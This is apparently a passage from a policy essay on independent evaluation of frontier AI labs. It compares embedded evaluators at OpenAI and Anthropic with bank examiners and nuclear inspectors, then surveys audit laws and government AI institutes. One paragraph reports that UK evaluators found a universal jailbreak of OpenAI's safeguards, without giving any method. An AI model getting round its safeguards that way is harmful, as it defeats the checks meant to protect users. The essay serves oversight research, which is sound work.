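Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

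OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to more employees. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

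The critics are right about the access granted so far. Transluce itself says its terms are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise in a later phase, and the planned follow-up with Transluce is meant to involve broader and deeper access.

New employees gradually learn which colleague understands an old piece of software and which official document nobody follows, much of it from chance remarks and from reading other people's messages. Evaluators who may talk only to approved people will learn less of this, even if they stay for years.

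### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal agency that supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at those with assets over $500 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

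Resident nuclear inspectors, bank examiners and their agencies have powers that METR lacks. Federal regulations give a resident nuclear inspector immediate access to the plant, equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid the plant to warn staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks it to. The NRC can shut the plant down. Bank examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can impose fines or remove managers.

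Gyges rejects Amodei's comparison partly because Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements, whereas a bank can't send its examiners away. Banks must have a regulator, though they have some choice of which one. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved its bank to a different federal regulator by changing the bank's charter.

The difference affects access to records as well as power. Confidential examination reports on a national bank belong to the government, so a new examiner can read the old files without asking the bank. If Anthropic replaced METR, the new evaluator would need METR's cooperation and Anthropic's permission to read METR's files.

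Nuclear and bank regulators both rotate their inspectors to keep them from growing too friendly with the staff they oversee. A resident nuclear inspector can normally stay at one plant for up to seven years, and the lead examiner at a large national bank usually moves on after about five. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. The agencies lose some knowledge of a plant or bank with each move, but they keep the files, and the inspector who moved usually still works for the agency and can answer questions.

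Rotation may be too slow to prevent deference. In 2009, after the financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why the bank's supervision had failed to spot trouble. Beim's report, based on interviews with about two dozen people at the bank, described examiners who deferred too much to the banks they supervised, employees who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and a search for consensus that weakened conclusions. One person recalled seeing "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

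If three weeks is typical, a limit of five or seven years does little. But this was one person's recollection, and Beim collected it when people were looking for an explanation of the crisis. The report also did not compare examiners who worked inside banks with those who visited occasionally, so although it is good evidence that deference existed at the New York Fed, it is weak evidence that working on site caused it.

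The report is still worrying for AI, because the New York Fed's examiners had legal authority, while METR has to rely on goodwill. One advantage METR has over them is that it publishes its findings. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, so outsiders have trouble telling whether an examiner has become lenient. Readers of METR's reports can at least see whether its criticism becomes milder over the years.

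Inspectors who know a site well can still miss a serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant. An NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had not properly followed up on relevant experience from elsewhere, and that the agency had not put together information it already had. A resident's knowledge of one site is most useful when it is compared with what other inspectors have seen.

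### What the audit laws require

A law can stop a developer from dismissing an auditor at will, but most measures so far are voluntary, not yet in force or not yet law.

| Measure | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year | From 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Would-be independent verification organizations must get a state designation, but developers don't have to use them | By 2028 |
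| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign must have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with exceptions | Published in July 2025; the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began that August |
| Proposed FRONTIER AI Act | Licensed verification organizations would assess large frontier developers every six months | Introduced in July 2026 |

The Illinois law is the firmest American commitment. Its auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law requires an audit every year, but the provision quoted by Charnock and colleagues only requires the developer to retain "a third party", which could be a different one each year. Kalkar and colleagues, who summarize the American measures, mention no requirement in the Illinois law for auditors to brief their successors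 or use methods that those successors could repeat, and no shared archive.

Annual audits also leave a long gap between visits. Between June and September 2026, METR tested four Anthropic models. An annual auditor would have to reconstruct decisions about several generations of models at once, partly by interviewing people who had since changed jobs. Auditors would also forget more between visits than they would under the FRONTIER AI Act's six-month interval, unless work for other AI clients kept them in practice.

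California's law comes closer to requiring repeatable methods. An organization that wants a designation from the state's Government Operations Agency must demonstrate expertise, independence and "documented methods" for evaluating AI. How much this helps depends on how detailed the documentation is. The agency could ask for past versions of the methods and a log of changes, which would give it the beginnings of an archive, but Kalkar and colleagues mention no such plan in their summary. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which should at least make it easier to find out who did earlier work.

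The EU Code provides the most for a later reader. Besides its ten-year rule on developers' records, it asks for reproducible evaluations. The AI Office could also use the reports it receives to compare companies and generations of models. But evaluators cannot use the Office as a library, so a new evaluator would still depend on the developer for its predecessor's work. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it has had little time to show how closely it will read the reports.

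Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the US Department of Commerce would license the assessors. Kalkar and colleagues describe the bill only briefly and mention no handover or archive either, but a licensing body could easily add both by requiring assessors, as a condition of their license, to keep test records and share them with a licensed successor. Since every assessor would answer to the same department, a developer could not block the transfer by refusing consent.

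Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding come with a record of the exact version tested, its connected tools and data, the permitted uses, and whatever the evaluators left out. They mean this to prevent people from applying a finding too widely, but a later auditor under any of these laws could also use the record to see what had changed and which earlier conclusions might still hold.

They are less enthusiastic about embedded assessors. In their view, treating them as the model for independent verification makes it normal for evaluators to work on the company's terms, and neglects hospitals, schools and other organizations that use AI. But the two approaches could complement each other. A resident team learns how a developer works, and an auditor with legal authority could check whether that team had stopped asking difficult questions.

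### Government institutes

A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees or other clients, so it could retain test knowledge for longer than a contractor. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024, which gave staff in two governments experience with the same model. The British institute also maintains Inspect, the harness METR currently uses, which other evaluators could keep using if METR closed.

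Having permanent staff does not guarantee an evaluator continued access to the systems it tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against hacking in April. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute, which knew how the earlier safeguards had failed, could not properly test the final version before release.

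Governments also change their minds. The Commerce Department had reportedly chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the American center, then reversed the decision as Burns was joining. Transformer reported that the job would go to Chris Fall, who had led the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Fall may well be a good director, but an institute can't easily plan a ten-year archive if its leadership depends on last-minute political decisions. Both institutes were renamed in 2025, and the British one said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. When a government drops a subject, the people who know it tend to leave, even if the institute survives.

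Funding is a further risk. Congress set aside at most $10 million for the American institute in 2024, far less than Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend. Even an office whose role is set out in law can be cut, as the Pentagon's test office was in 2025.

The British and American institutes could reduce some of this risk fairly cheaply by each holding a sealed copy of the other's test tasks, transcripts and scoring decisions, so that a budget cut in one country would not destroy the only set. Developers would have to agree, since the files would contain their secrets, and some results would be too sensitive to share even between allies. The institutes would also need to keep exchanging staff so that each had people who could use the other's files.
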